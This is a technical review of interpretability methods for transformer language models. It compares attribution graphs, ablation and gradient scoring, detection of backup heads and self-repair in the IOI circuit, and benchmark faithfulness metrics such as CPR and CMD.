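The clearest gain came from asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind "Yes" and "No" received strong inputs from similar features on the word "banana", so the original kind of graph couldn't explain the different answers. Different heads carried the information in each case. One set attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to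 "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones.

For the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend more to positions with a "correct answer" feature. But error nodes still obscured much of how the model identifies 1945 as correct.

The method explains attention scores, but the output depends on attention weights. Each weight depends on the scores at all positions, so explaining one score isn't enough to explain its weight. For example, scores of 2.2 and 0 give weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and so do scores of 12.2 and 10. Kamath and colleagues calculate the pairs for every position, but have no automatic way to find the ones that kept attention away from another position.

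Another option is to replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Anthropic researchers reported in their Transformer Circuits Thread that an early attempt found heads that seemed to perform induction, but the results were "always somewhat messy". In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Lorsa, a sparse replacement designed to split attention into understandable units. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, researchers can now generate graphs with both kinds of replacement for Qwen3-1.7B.

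*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains the model to attend to fewer positions. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution behind an average edge. As with dropout, though, the simpler explanation applies to the retrained network rather than the original.

### The same test on image generators

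Researchers have also applied attribution graphs to models that handle images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to Gemma 3, where a graph for a simple question about a picture takes 20 minutes on one H100 chip. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied them to FLUX.1[schnell], which generates a picture from noise in four steps. In the part of the model they studied, text and image have separate MLPs and exchange information only through attention.

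They trained a transcoder for each of these MLPs in 16 layers and froze attention and normalisation in the same way. Each graph covers one feature at one position and one step, rather than a whole image. For text features, other features supplied 84% of the input that the graph was built to explain. For image features, they supplied only 46%, and error nodes supplied another 30%.

Mazur and colleagues tested 86 graphs by removing each graph's 30 most influential features from the original model, one at a time, and measuring the effect on the other 29. The average rank correlation between the measured effects and the graph's predictions was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. They consider the image result comparable to Anthropic's 0.72. Their test was harder in one respect, because they let attention respond to each removal, so the measured effects included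 routes that the graph leaves out.

That makes 0.68 fairly encouraging, although the models and procedures differ too much to compare directly. Pairs with similar predicted influence could also differ tenfold or more in their actual effects. The average correlations on two other image generators were 0.62 and 0.58.

### Steering as a check

Removing a feature often barely changes a model's output, so researchers who want to test a graph change features by larger amounts. Ameisen and colleagues usually set features to the negative of their original values, and one group of features in their acronym example had a noticeable effect only at −5 times its original value. Grant and colleagues point out that some experiments multiply features by up to 15, citing *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. Mazur and colleagues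 used multipliers from −80 to +100.

A transcoder feature's activation is always zero or positive, so an intervention that multiplies it by a negative number gives it a value that no input can produce. Decomposition is based on leaving the forward pass unchanged, but part of the evidence that its graphs are right comes from interventions that may be far off-distribution.

Ameisen and colleagues think they need large multipliers because their experiments capture each mechanism only partly. Suppose ten similar features each add 1 to a signal. Setting one to zero leaves a signal of 9, while multiplying it by −9 reduces the signal to 0. If all ten write in the same direction, later layers receive the same input as when the signal is naturally absent. If their directions differ, the result may be a vector that never occurs naturally and could act through a hidden pathway.

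Their choice of layers is another reason for caution. In the acronym experiments, they tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect on the output. This helps show that a feature can have the predicted effect, but it exaggerates how large that effect typically is.

One safeguard is to steer other features equally hard. Mazur and colleagues found a feature for reflections in water and mirrors. When they set it to −30 times its value, the reflections often faded or disappeared. They applied the same multiplier to two features in the same layer with much less influence in the graph, and all 85 test images stayed unchanged. A large multiplier alone evidently doesn't ruin an image. But the multiplier scales a feature's existing activation, so this control is fair only if those two features were about as active as the first.

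The best test compared ways of choosing which features to steer. FLUX tends to draw a red stop sign even when the prompt asks for a white one, so the test suppressed the image feature for red together with three text features, all at −80 times their values. It varied how the three text features were chosen, using eight prompts with 30 images each.

| Companions | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
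|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| None, red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Chosen from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The multiplier was the same throughout, so the differences depend on which features were chosen. The graph's advantage over co-activation in producing the right colour wasn't statistically significant, but its choices destroyed fewer objects. However, on "a blue strawberry on a white plate", the graph's choices destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images. Mazur and colleagues think the model relies on the colour red to draw a recognisable strawberry. With a multiplier of −80, it is hard to tell that explanation from the simpler one that the intervention broke the computation.

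## Which methods detect backup components

A backup component is difficult to find with either approach, because it contributes little until the component it backs up is removed.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues identified the eight backup name movers in the IOI circuit by ablating the three name movers and measuring which heads' direct effects changed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablation on GPT-2 small, replacing the name movers' outputs with zeros. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The table shows how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference.

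| Heads | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The name movers' contribution fell by 2.52. The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.16, so the other heads compensated for about as much of the loss as the backups did. These other heads include the two negative name movers, which may have lowered the logit for "Mary" less once the name movers had stopped raising it.

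When the researchers ablated the eleven name movers and backups one at a time, the effects on the logit difference added up to 0.67. Ablating all eleven together lowered it by 1.30, so testing single heads would underestimate the group's effect by about half.

McGrath and colleagues had seen something similar on a larger scale when they ablated whole layers of the seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla on factual prompts. Later layers partly compensated for the ablation, which the researchers called the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLPs partly cancel the output of earlier components, and cancel less of it after an ablation.

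### How much of an ablation the network repairs

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour on ordinary text, ablating one attention head at a time with activations from unrelated passages. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. After the ablation it adds roughly nothing, so its direct effect has changed by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

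They averaged this over the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. On average, many heads in the later layers of several model families were partly repaired, but the amount of repair varied greatly between tokens. In Pythia-410M, the network might repair almost none of a head's effect on one token and more than all of it on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the effect of ablation. A fixed correction factor therefore could not convert an ablation result into a head's true importance.

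Rushing and Nanda think circuit analysis can often still work when ablation understates components' effects, because a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that they stay near the top of a ranking. This argument is weaker for a component that is borderline, or if the network fully compensates for its ablation.

### Repair without a replacement

Some self-repair needs no other component to respond. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, and the smaller divisor in the final normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. If S is the original divisor and S′ is the new one, and only the normalisation responds,

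change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect changes by −0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale repairs 0.19 of the 0.5 drop. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resampled values, 99% with means and 100% with zeros.

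Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Elsewhere in the paper they give 30% as its share of self-repair, which is a smaller amount. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, normalisation would offset 0.15 on the first reading and 0.09 on the second. They measured the share of the direct effect. They treat the figure as a rough indication because they had to cap it between 0% and 100% on each token to get a usable average.

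They also traced part of the repair to individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the measured self-repair is 0.7. This repair occurs because the neuron stops cancelling part of the head's contribution, not because another component replaces the head. These erasure neurons can have large effects. In a Llama-7B layer with 11,008 neurons, the most active repairer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

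A backup head and an erasure neuron can therefore produce the same self-repair score. Only the backup head can do the ablated component's work, and this difference matters when listing every component that can perform a task.

### When single ablations and gradients fail together

Both approaches can miss the same important attention score because of the softmax. In an example from Edin and colleagues, a head attends to three positions with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If a researcher removes either of the first two scores, the softmax moves that position's weight to the other one, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. Removing both scores moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

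The gradient is no better. For a score at position j it is

sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where s is an attention weight and g is how fast the output rises with the weight on that position. For the first score this gives 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0, and the second score also has a gradient of zero. Single ablations and gradients agree perfectly here, and a researcher who took their agreement as confirmation would discard both scores.

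A real softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. With scores of 4, 4 and 0, the weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the output is 0.991. Lowering one of the large scores to 0 reduces the output by 0.009, while lowering both reduces it by 0.324. Edin and colleagues call this effect attention self-repair. They found it in every input they examined, with averages of 65 to 1,200 cases per input across models and datasets. These counts also depend on the thresholds they chose for counting cases.

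The proposed remedy is a modified gradient called GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications). It leaves the forward run unchanged, but in the backward pass it recomputes each softmax at a higher temperature, dividing all the scores by a constant. The paper uses a constant of 2, which changes the scores in the example to 2, 2 and 0 and raises the third weight from 0.009 to 0.063. The product of the first and third weights, which determines the size of the first score's gradient here, rises from 0.0045 to 0.030. GIM also holds the normalisation divisors constant and applies the half rule to products.

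GIM aims to estimate the effect of changing several scores together. Edin and colleagues explain the reason with Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner, stopping either one doesn't save him, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither was responsible. But patching an early component might change only one of the scores, and then the individual effect is the right one to estimate. GIM always assumes that all the interacting scores change, which Edin and colleagues admit is naive.

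GIM does well on a public benchmark for finding circuits, but its attention correction, a temperature change, may not be the main reason. The researchers removed each modification in turn and tested how well GIM found the input words behind a prediction. For Gemma 2 2B on yes/no questions, the average damage from deleting the words it ranked highest was 0.59 with the full method, 0.53 without the temperature change, 0.37 without the constant divisor and 0.09 without the half rule. On some other models and datasets, removing the temperature change made no difference or helped slightly.

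### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Attention self-repair is a small OR gate, since either score is enough. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) look for the same structure between the components of a circuit. They add a third gate to AND and OR, called ADDER, in which the inputs contribute independently. If a component outputs A + B and both inputs are 1, removing one lowers the output from 2 to 1, and restoring one after removing both raises it from 0 to 1. Noising and denoising should therefore each find both inputs.

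A researcher can sort connections by running the same circuit search twice, once with noising and once with denoising, which roughly doubles the work. Connections that appear only with noising belong to AND gates, those that appear only with denoising belong to OR gates, and those that appear in both searches belong to ADDER gates.

Most circuit searches use only noising, and how many of an OR gate's inputs they miss depends on the method. Methods that learn a mask over the connections usually keep one input, as ACDC does, and the mask's starting values determine which one. Gradient scoring keeps none, because each input looks unimportant while the others are intact.

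Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared circuits of the same size found in GPT-2 small by noising alone and by the combined search. Removing the circuits found by the combined search did more damage, so they had captured more of what the model uses. They also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, the combined search reduced the average difference between two runs by about 22 connections with ACDC and 90 with a learned mask. The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role in the published circuit, and the AND gates joined heads with different roles, as expected if the sorting is right.

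If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, ADDER inputs will be mislabelled as AND inputs, so the researchers kept the two circuits about the same size. Their completeness test measures the damage from removing a circuit. It is easier to run than Wang and colleagues' comparison over all subsets, but less strict.

The combined search also seems unlikely to find a backup that contributes little in both runs, as happens when the name movers work normally on both prompts. Swapping the backup's activation then has little effect in either direction.

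### What an ordinary run can reveal

In the attention example, both positions are active. A decomposition that holds the attention weights constant assigns 0.5 to each value but nothing to either score. A dormant backup makes a much smaller contribution for the decomposition to detect. In GPT-2 small, the average backup name mover contributes 0.07 to the logit difference in an ordinary run, compared with 0.84 for the average name mover.

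Gong and colleagues prove that some methods can't detect a perfectly dormant backup at all. Their example has the form

output = q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 when the primary component works and 0 when it has been removed, and b is the backup's activation, which is 1. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup has no effect and its gradient is zero. A useless component with the same activation has exactly the same scores. Once q is 0, the backup supplies the whole output and the useless component still supplies nothing.

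The proof covers any score that uses only a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, but not scores that relate two components. Here the slope for b is 1 − q, which changes with q, while the useless component's slope is always zero. A mixed second derivative taken in the ordinary run would therefore distinguish b from the useless component.

### Removing the primary heads first

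Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues introduced in July 2026, measures each candidate twice:

1. Ablate the candidate in the intact model and record the size of the change in output.
2. Ablate the known primary components together, and use the result as a new baseline.
3. Ablate the candidate as well, and record the size of the further change.
4. Subtract the size in step 1 from the size in step 3, and rank the candidates by the result.

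Without the subtraction, a head that is important in both states would rank highly. The size of a change is the variance of the changes across all the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. The researcher therefore has to specify the primary components but not a right answer.

In the earlier three-node network, where B outputs 3 − A when that is positive, ablating B alone has no effect, but ablating it after removing A lowers the output from 3 to 0. With one primary component, the growth in the candidate's effect equals the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. With several primary components, the growth also includes every higher-order interaction, so the researcher doesn't have to measure each one.

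The researchers removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so ranking at random would score 0.5 on average.

| Method | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Attribution patching | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
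| AtP\* (GradDrop part) | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | Not reported | Not reported |

The 0.94 for ablation comes from conditional co-ablation. Gradients do almost as well when they are also measured before and after removing the name movers. Finding these backups depends much more on comparing the model with and without the name movers than on choosing between ablations and gradients. The gradient version still needs an intervention to remove the name movers, so researchers can't make this comparison by only decomposing the original run.

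A score of 0.94 can make the results look better than they are. Only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads, and six were among the top 20. The comparison also slightly understates single ablation's performance, since its score rose to 0.75 with mean ablation instead of zero ablation. The same change raised conditional co-ablation's score to 0.97.

The result depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those similar to the name movers in depth, damage done and how much they changed the output. Removing these sets gave an average score of 0.40, while removing a single real name mover gave 0.94. Holding the normalisation divisors constant raised the score from 0.94 to 0.98, so rescaling can't explain the method's success on this task.

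The labels are somewhat circular, since Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the name movers. Ranking heads by the change in their direct effect on the logit difference, which is close to that original test, scored 0.97. To avoid this circularity, Gong and colleagues used only the intact model to build another reference group of five heads that attend to the indirect object and can copy it, but contribute little. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.98 at finding these heads, and single ablation scored 0.44.

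This check also shows that ordinary runs contain more information about backups than gradients and single ablations suggest. On its own, attention to the indirect object scored 0.96 on the original eight backups, and a measure of how closely each head's output size follows the name movers' scored 0.93. The first measure requires knowing what name movers do, and the second requires knowing which heads they are. A researcher who knows either could draw up a good shortlist without ablating anything, then use ablation to find out which candidates actually take over.

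The researchers tested whether the selected heads compensate for the name movers by removing the name movers and holding other heads at their original outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond. Holding the eight known backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and holding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90. This is good evidence that these heads compensate. But a large drop isn't enough to identify a backup, because holding the top eight heads from AtP\*, which included none of the known backups, lowered the logit difference by 1.36.

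The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across twelve tests in GPT-2 small, covering four kinds of head and three sentence templates or sets of sequences, conditional co-ablation's ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head contributed to the repair. In eight other models, the researchers removed four induction heads plus ten more heads, with each method choosing its own ten. Averaged over model families, removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 6.7 times as much damage as removing random ones. The ratio was 6.6 for attribution patching in the intact model and 6.9 for AtP\*, so conditional co-ablation no longer had the clear advantage it had shown on the known backups.

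### Compensation as a dose response

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair reflects how later components already depend on the ablated one in the intact model. On this account, ablation reveals that dependence rather than causing a reaction to damage.

They describe an ablation by its dose, which measures how far it moves a component between its values on two matched prompts. If m is the midpoint of the two values, Δ is the partner prompt's value minus the original one, and v is the replacement, then

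λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Doses between −1 and 1 keep the component between the two natural values.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one. On the true statement, zero ablation gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which overshoots the false statement's value. On the false statement, the same ablation gives a dose of +2, so it strengthens the signal the researcher wanted to remove. This is one way spoofing can happen. When the two natural values are close, even mean ablation can give an extreme dose, and Ahmad and colleagues found mean ablations with doses as large as 5.1.

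Their main experiments asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true. They first found one or two neurons in each model that carried over half of the effect on the answer. They then set these neurons to various doses and measured how much a later direction helped the right answer, by swapping its activation with the one from the partner prompt under the mirror-image dose. Between −1 and 1, the results roughly followed a straight line:

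contribution = own + γλ

One neuron in Gemma 2 9B has an own contribution of −0.33 on true statements and a slope γ of −0.73. It lowers the right answer's margin by 1.06 at the normal dose of 1 and by 0.33 at 0, and raises it by 0.40 at −1. The neuron had only been opposing a signal that was no longer there, but comparing doses 1 and −1 alone would make it look like a backup.

Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays. They fitted the lines at three doses and tested them at two others, where the lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Slightly curved fits predicted the new points better, so the straight line is an approximation.

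On the IOI task, they changed the dose of two name movers in layer 9 and examined the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 7 in layer 10, a negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope at −0.89, seven times the size of the next. This fits the suspicion that some of the compensation outside the backup group came from negative name movers suppressing the correct name less.

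The account fits the backup heads less well. Only four of the eight that Wang and colleagues identified followed the line. Of the other four, two are in layer 9, where the intervention couldn't affect them, and two had slopes indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers measured the intact model as they had for the true/false task, all ten later heads passed, but the lines predicted new doses less accurately. The number of heads that pass therefore depends partly on the choice of reference.

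The claim that zero ablation gives unnatural doses is also based on the true/false task. For IOI, the paper reports doses only for mean ablation. These doses centred on 0 for both name movers, but 40% fell outside the natural range for one name mover and 8% for the other.

### What would decide between the two accounts

The two papers' findings agree more than their wording suggests. As Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the average loss from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The rise is almost linear, with no sign of a sudden switch, and the backups were already contributing slightly before the name movers were scaled down. This supports the idea that backups respond in proportion to a signal they always receive.

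An experiment by Rushing and Nanda suggests the same thing. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began to move names. Both groups may therefore respond to the same cue, and something written to the residual stream between them may suppress the backups. However, this experiment is equivalent to zeroing every component in between, so it could have had other effects.

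But a head with a negative slope doesn't necessarily oppose the answer in the intact model. A head with an own contribution of 0.15 and a slope of −0.08 adds 0.07 at the normal dose, 0.15 at the midpoint and 0.23 at −1, so it helps throughout this range, and helps more as the name movers' signal weakens. The third name mover, in layer 10, also has a negative slope, though it normally promotes the right name. "Counterweight" therefore covers both heads that oppose the answer less as the signal weakens and heads that support it more because earlier heads suppress them less. Only the second kind is a backup in the usual sense. Conditional co-ablation should distinguish them, because the head's effect shrinks in the first case and grows in the second.

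Extreme doses also can't explain all of the compensation, because conditional co-ablation detected the backups slightly better with mean replacement, which Ahmad and colleagues place near the neutral dose on average. The test would still be worth repeating with only the pairs of prompts on which the dose stays in the natural range.

A sharper test would weaken a name mover only slightly. If the relationship is fixed, the change in a backup's contribution when the name mover weakens by 1% should predict how much it grows when the name mover is removed. If the backup responds only after a substantial loss, its contribution should barely change at first and then rise more steeply. In both papers, the smallest reported changes on IOI went a quarter of the way to the partner's value or to zero, which is too far to distinguish these two cases.

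The test would also need curves for individual prompts. If a head switches on abruptly, but at a different dose for each prompt, the average over hundreds of prompts could be a smooth curve. Rushing and Nanda found variation between tokens, which makes this a real possibility.

Experiments that compare these methods should change the same heads and use the same measure. When Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers, the direct contribution of head 6 in layer 10 tripled from 0.07 to 0.21. Ahmad and colleagues changed only two of them, measured total effects, and found a slope for this head of −0.012 with a standard error of 0.007. The difference could come from the third name mover or from the choice between direct and total effects.

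If small changes in the intact model predict what happens after removal, researchers could look for backups by measuring how pairs of components interact, without ablating anything. The weights may also help. Among the ten later IOI heads, the match between the name movers' output weights and a head's query weights had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the size of that head's slope. But the match doesn't show whether the slope is positive or negative, so researchers would still have to intervene to find out whether a head was a backup or an opponent.

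## How to judge the methods when they disagree

Researchers usually judge a decomposition by how closely it reproduces the results of patching. Jafari and colleagues judged relevance patching this way, and Zhang and Wang, who call activation patching a "gold-standard causal metric", did the same for gradient estimates. Such a comparison can't reveal errors in patching, because every disagreement is counted as the other method's error.

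That is fair if the question is what happens when one activation changes, since patching makes the change and measures the result. Other questions may call for a different standard. In the three-node network with a backup, a score of 4 for A correctly describes where the output came from, even though it wrongly predicts what removing A would do. The effects of changing activations one at a time also don't always reveal the smallest set of parts that keeps a network working.

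Researchers have therefore tried two other tests. One is to ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the circuit still does the task. The other is to build a model around a circuit chosen in advance and see which methods find it.

### Scoring whole circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes a public leaderboard for circuit-finding methods. It covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and grade-school science questions, on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Every prompt has fixed counterfactual partners, so everyone measures the same contrasts.

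A method first scores every connection in the model. The evaluators keep the connections with the highest scores, give everything outside the circuit its value from the counterfactual prompt, and measure the logit difference m. The faithfulness of a circuit C in the full network N is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component at its counterfactual value. If the full model's logit difference is 3, the empty circuit's is −3 and the circuit's is 1.5, then f is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

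The evaluators repeat this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plot f against size. The area under the curve is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), where higher is better. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 is the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), where 0 is best. CPR measures how well a method finds components that help with the task, while CMD measures how well it explains everything the model does, including the parts that hurt performance. A circuit that left out the negative name movers might do the task better than the full model, which would raise its CPR but worsen its CMD.

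A useless ranking leaves f near 0 until the last step restores the whole model. The two largest sizes are 50% and 100%, so such a ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75, and random rankings do score close to that. Small circuits have little effect on either score, because sizes up to 10% of the connections make up only a tenth of the area. If a method's circuits were useless at every size up to 1% and perfect from 2% onwards, its CMD would be 0.014, which looks excellent. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 connections, nearly five times as many as ACDC kept for the greater-than task. A CMD close to zero is therefore little evidence that a method finds good small circuits, which are the ones people hope to understand.

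### What the benchmark results show

The table gives results for IOI on the two smallest models. The CMD figures come from Mueller and colleagues, and the CPR figures come from Edin and colleagues, who compared the same methods with GIM.

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen2.5-0.5B | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Information flow routes | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
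| Patching each connection | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Learned mask | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Patching each connection was the best method on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen its CMD was three times that of EAP, which only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They used fewer prompts for patching because it is slow, and the effects of changing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together. If the second explanation is right, a decomposition that matched patching perfectly would produce the same poor circuits. The learned mask, which considers many connections at once, wasn't the best method overall either.

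EAP's results on Qwen are also odd. Its CPR is no better than random, but its CMD is much better than random. The evaluators select connections by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. EAP therefore seems to have found many of the important connections without reliably identifying which of them helped.

Information flow routes, the only method in the table that uses neither gradients nor interventions, usually beat random rankings but did worse than the gradient methods. On IOI in Llama 3.1 8B it had a CMD of 0.84, worse than random. But the benchmark tests circuits on a particular contrast, which favours methods that use the counterfactual prompt, and information flow routes never use it. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge a similar advantage when they compare replacement values. As they expected, EAP did better with counterfactual values than with means or optimised constants,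 because the test also uses counterfactual values.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also measured CMD for relevance patching, using Llama 3.1 8B. Over five tasks, relevance patching and EAP both averaged 0.08, and EAP-IG averaged 0.10. The large improvements in correlation with patching that Jafari and colleagues reported barely show up in CMD.

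Zhang and Wang had more success with better estimates. Their five-step curvature correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six settings they tested. However, they measured a CMD of 0.04 for EAP on IOI in Qwen, where Mueller and colleagues had measured 0.16, so small differences between scores from different papers probably mean very little.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

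Outside a benchmark, researchers choose their own ablation procedures. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same one. They then retested the IOI circuit, which had kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced head outputs with means at specific positions.

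Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score considerably. Ablating at every position lowered it. Using resampled values instead of means also lowered it, but this difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Averaging over more sentences to compute the means raised the score. Miller and colleagues think ablating connections at specific positions most closely matches the original hypothesis, and doing so gave a median score well over 100%.

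The score can depend even on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so the circuit recovers 100%. But if we calculate the percentages first, we get 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Miller and colleagues also got a higher score on the real circuit when they calculated percentages first. Scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

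More careful measurement can't settle every disagreement, because the choice of ablation partly determines what the task is. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that a compiler built from a short program. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries information that the model uses only to determine each token's position. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the circuit can omit the connection. Zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit has to include the connection.

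This explains why ACDC did poorly on this model and a similar one when it replaced activations with values from altered prompts (resampling), but perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Conmy and colleagues had scored both versions against the circuit needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues scored the resampling version against the circuit needed under resampling, ACDC and two other algorithms all recovered it perfectly.

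They recommend choosing the ablation to fit the question. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation suits one who takes that as given. This advice is sensible, but Li and Janson found that zero ablation also does a lot of damage unrelated to missing information. A researcher who picks it for the broader question will have to separate that damage from the effect of losing the information.

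### Why GIM can win one comparison and lose another

GIM, the modified gradient that allows for interactions, has the best published CPR results among the methods here. Over eleven combinations of model and task, it averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP, and came first in ten. Edin and colleagues chose its temperature setting on two text classification tasks, so they didn't tune it to the benchmark. On CMD it was only about as good as EAP-IG. They suggest that GIM is particularly good at separating helpful connections from harmful ones, which doesn't improve a CMD score.

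A circuit that behaved exactly like the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. An average of 2.13 means GIM's circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. GIM succeeds at finding helpful components, but "more faithful" is an odd description of circuits that differ this much from the model.

Zhang and Wang tested GIM on single attention heads, using activation patching as the reference. GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average error for the five most important heads was 54.7% with GIM and 18.1% with attribution patching. On factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B, GIM's top five included 24% of the true top five heads on average, against 46% for attribution patching.

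These results can both be right. In an OR circuit with two heads, the correct single effect of each head is 0, so a method that gives each head 0.5 is wrong about both. But a circuit built from that method's scores will include both heads and work, while one built from the correct single effects may leave out both and fail. Zhang and Wang similarly conclude that accuracy on single components and the faithfulness of a circuit are separate goals.

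The five-step correction, which aims at single effects, had a lower CPR than GIM in five of the six settings that both papers cover and tied with it on GPT-2 small. On IOI in Gemma 2 2B, it scored 2.15 and GIM scored 3.54.

Zhang and Wang may not have tested the full GIM method in the head-by-head comparison, though, because they describe only the softmax change when they explain their implementation. In a separate experiment on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, GIM had a smaller error than attribution patching, 2.6% against 4.4%. These figures appear to be typical errors over all heads. If so, GIM is more accurate than attribution patching for the average head but less accurate for the most important ones.

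### Models with a known circuit

Researchers who build a circuit into a model can check a method's answer against it without first deciding whether patching or decomposition is right. Gupta and colleagues released a collection of such models, InterpBench, in 2024. Following their example, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it.

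| Method | Score on the known circuit |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, mean replacement | 0.78 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 |
| EAP, counterfactual replacement | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 |

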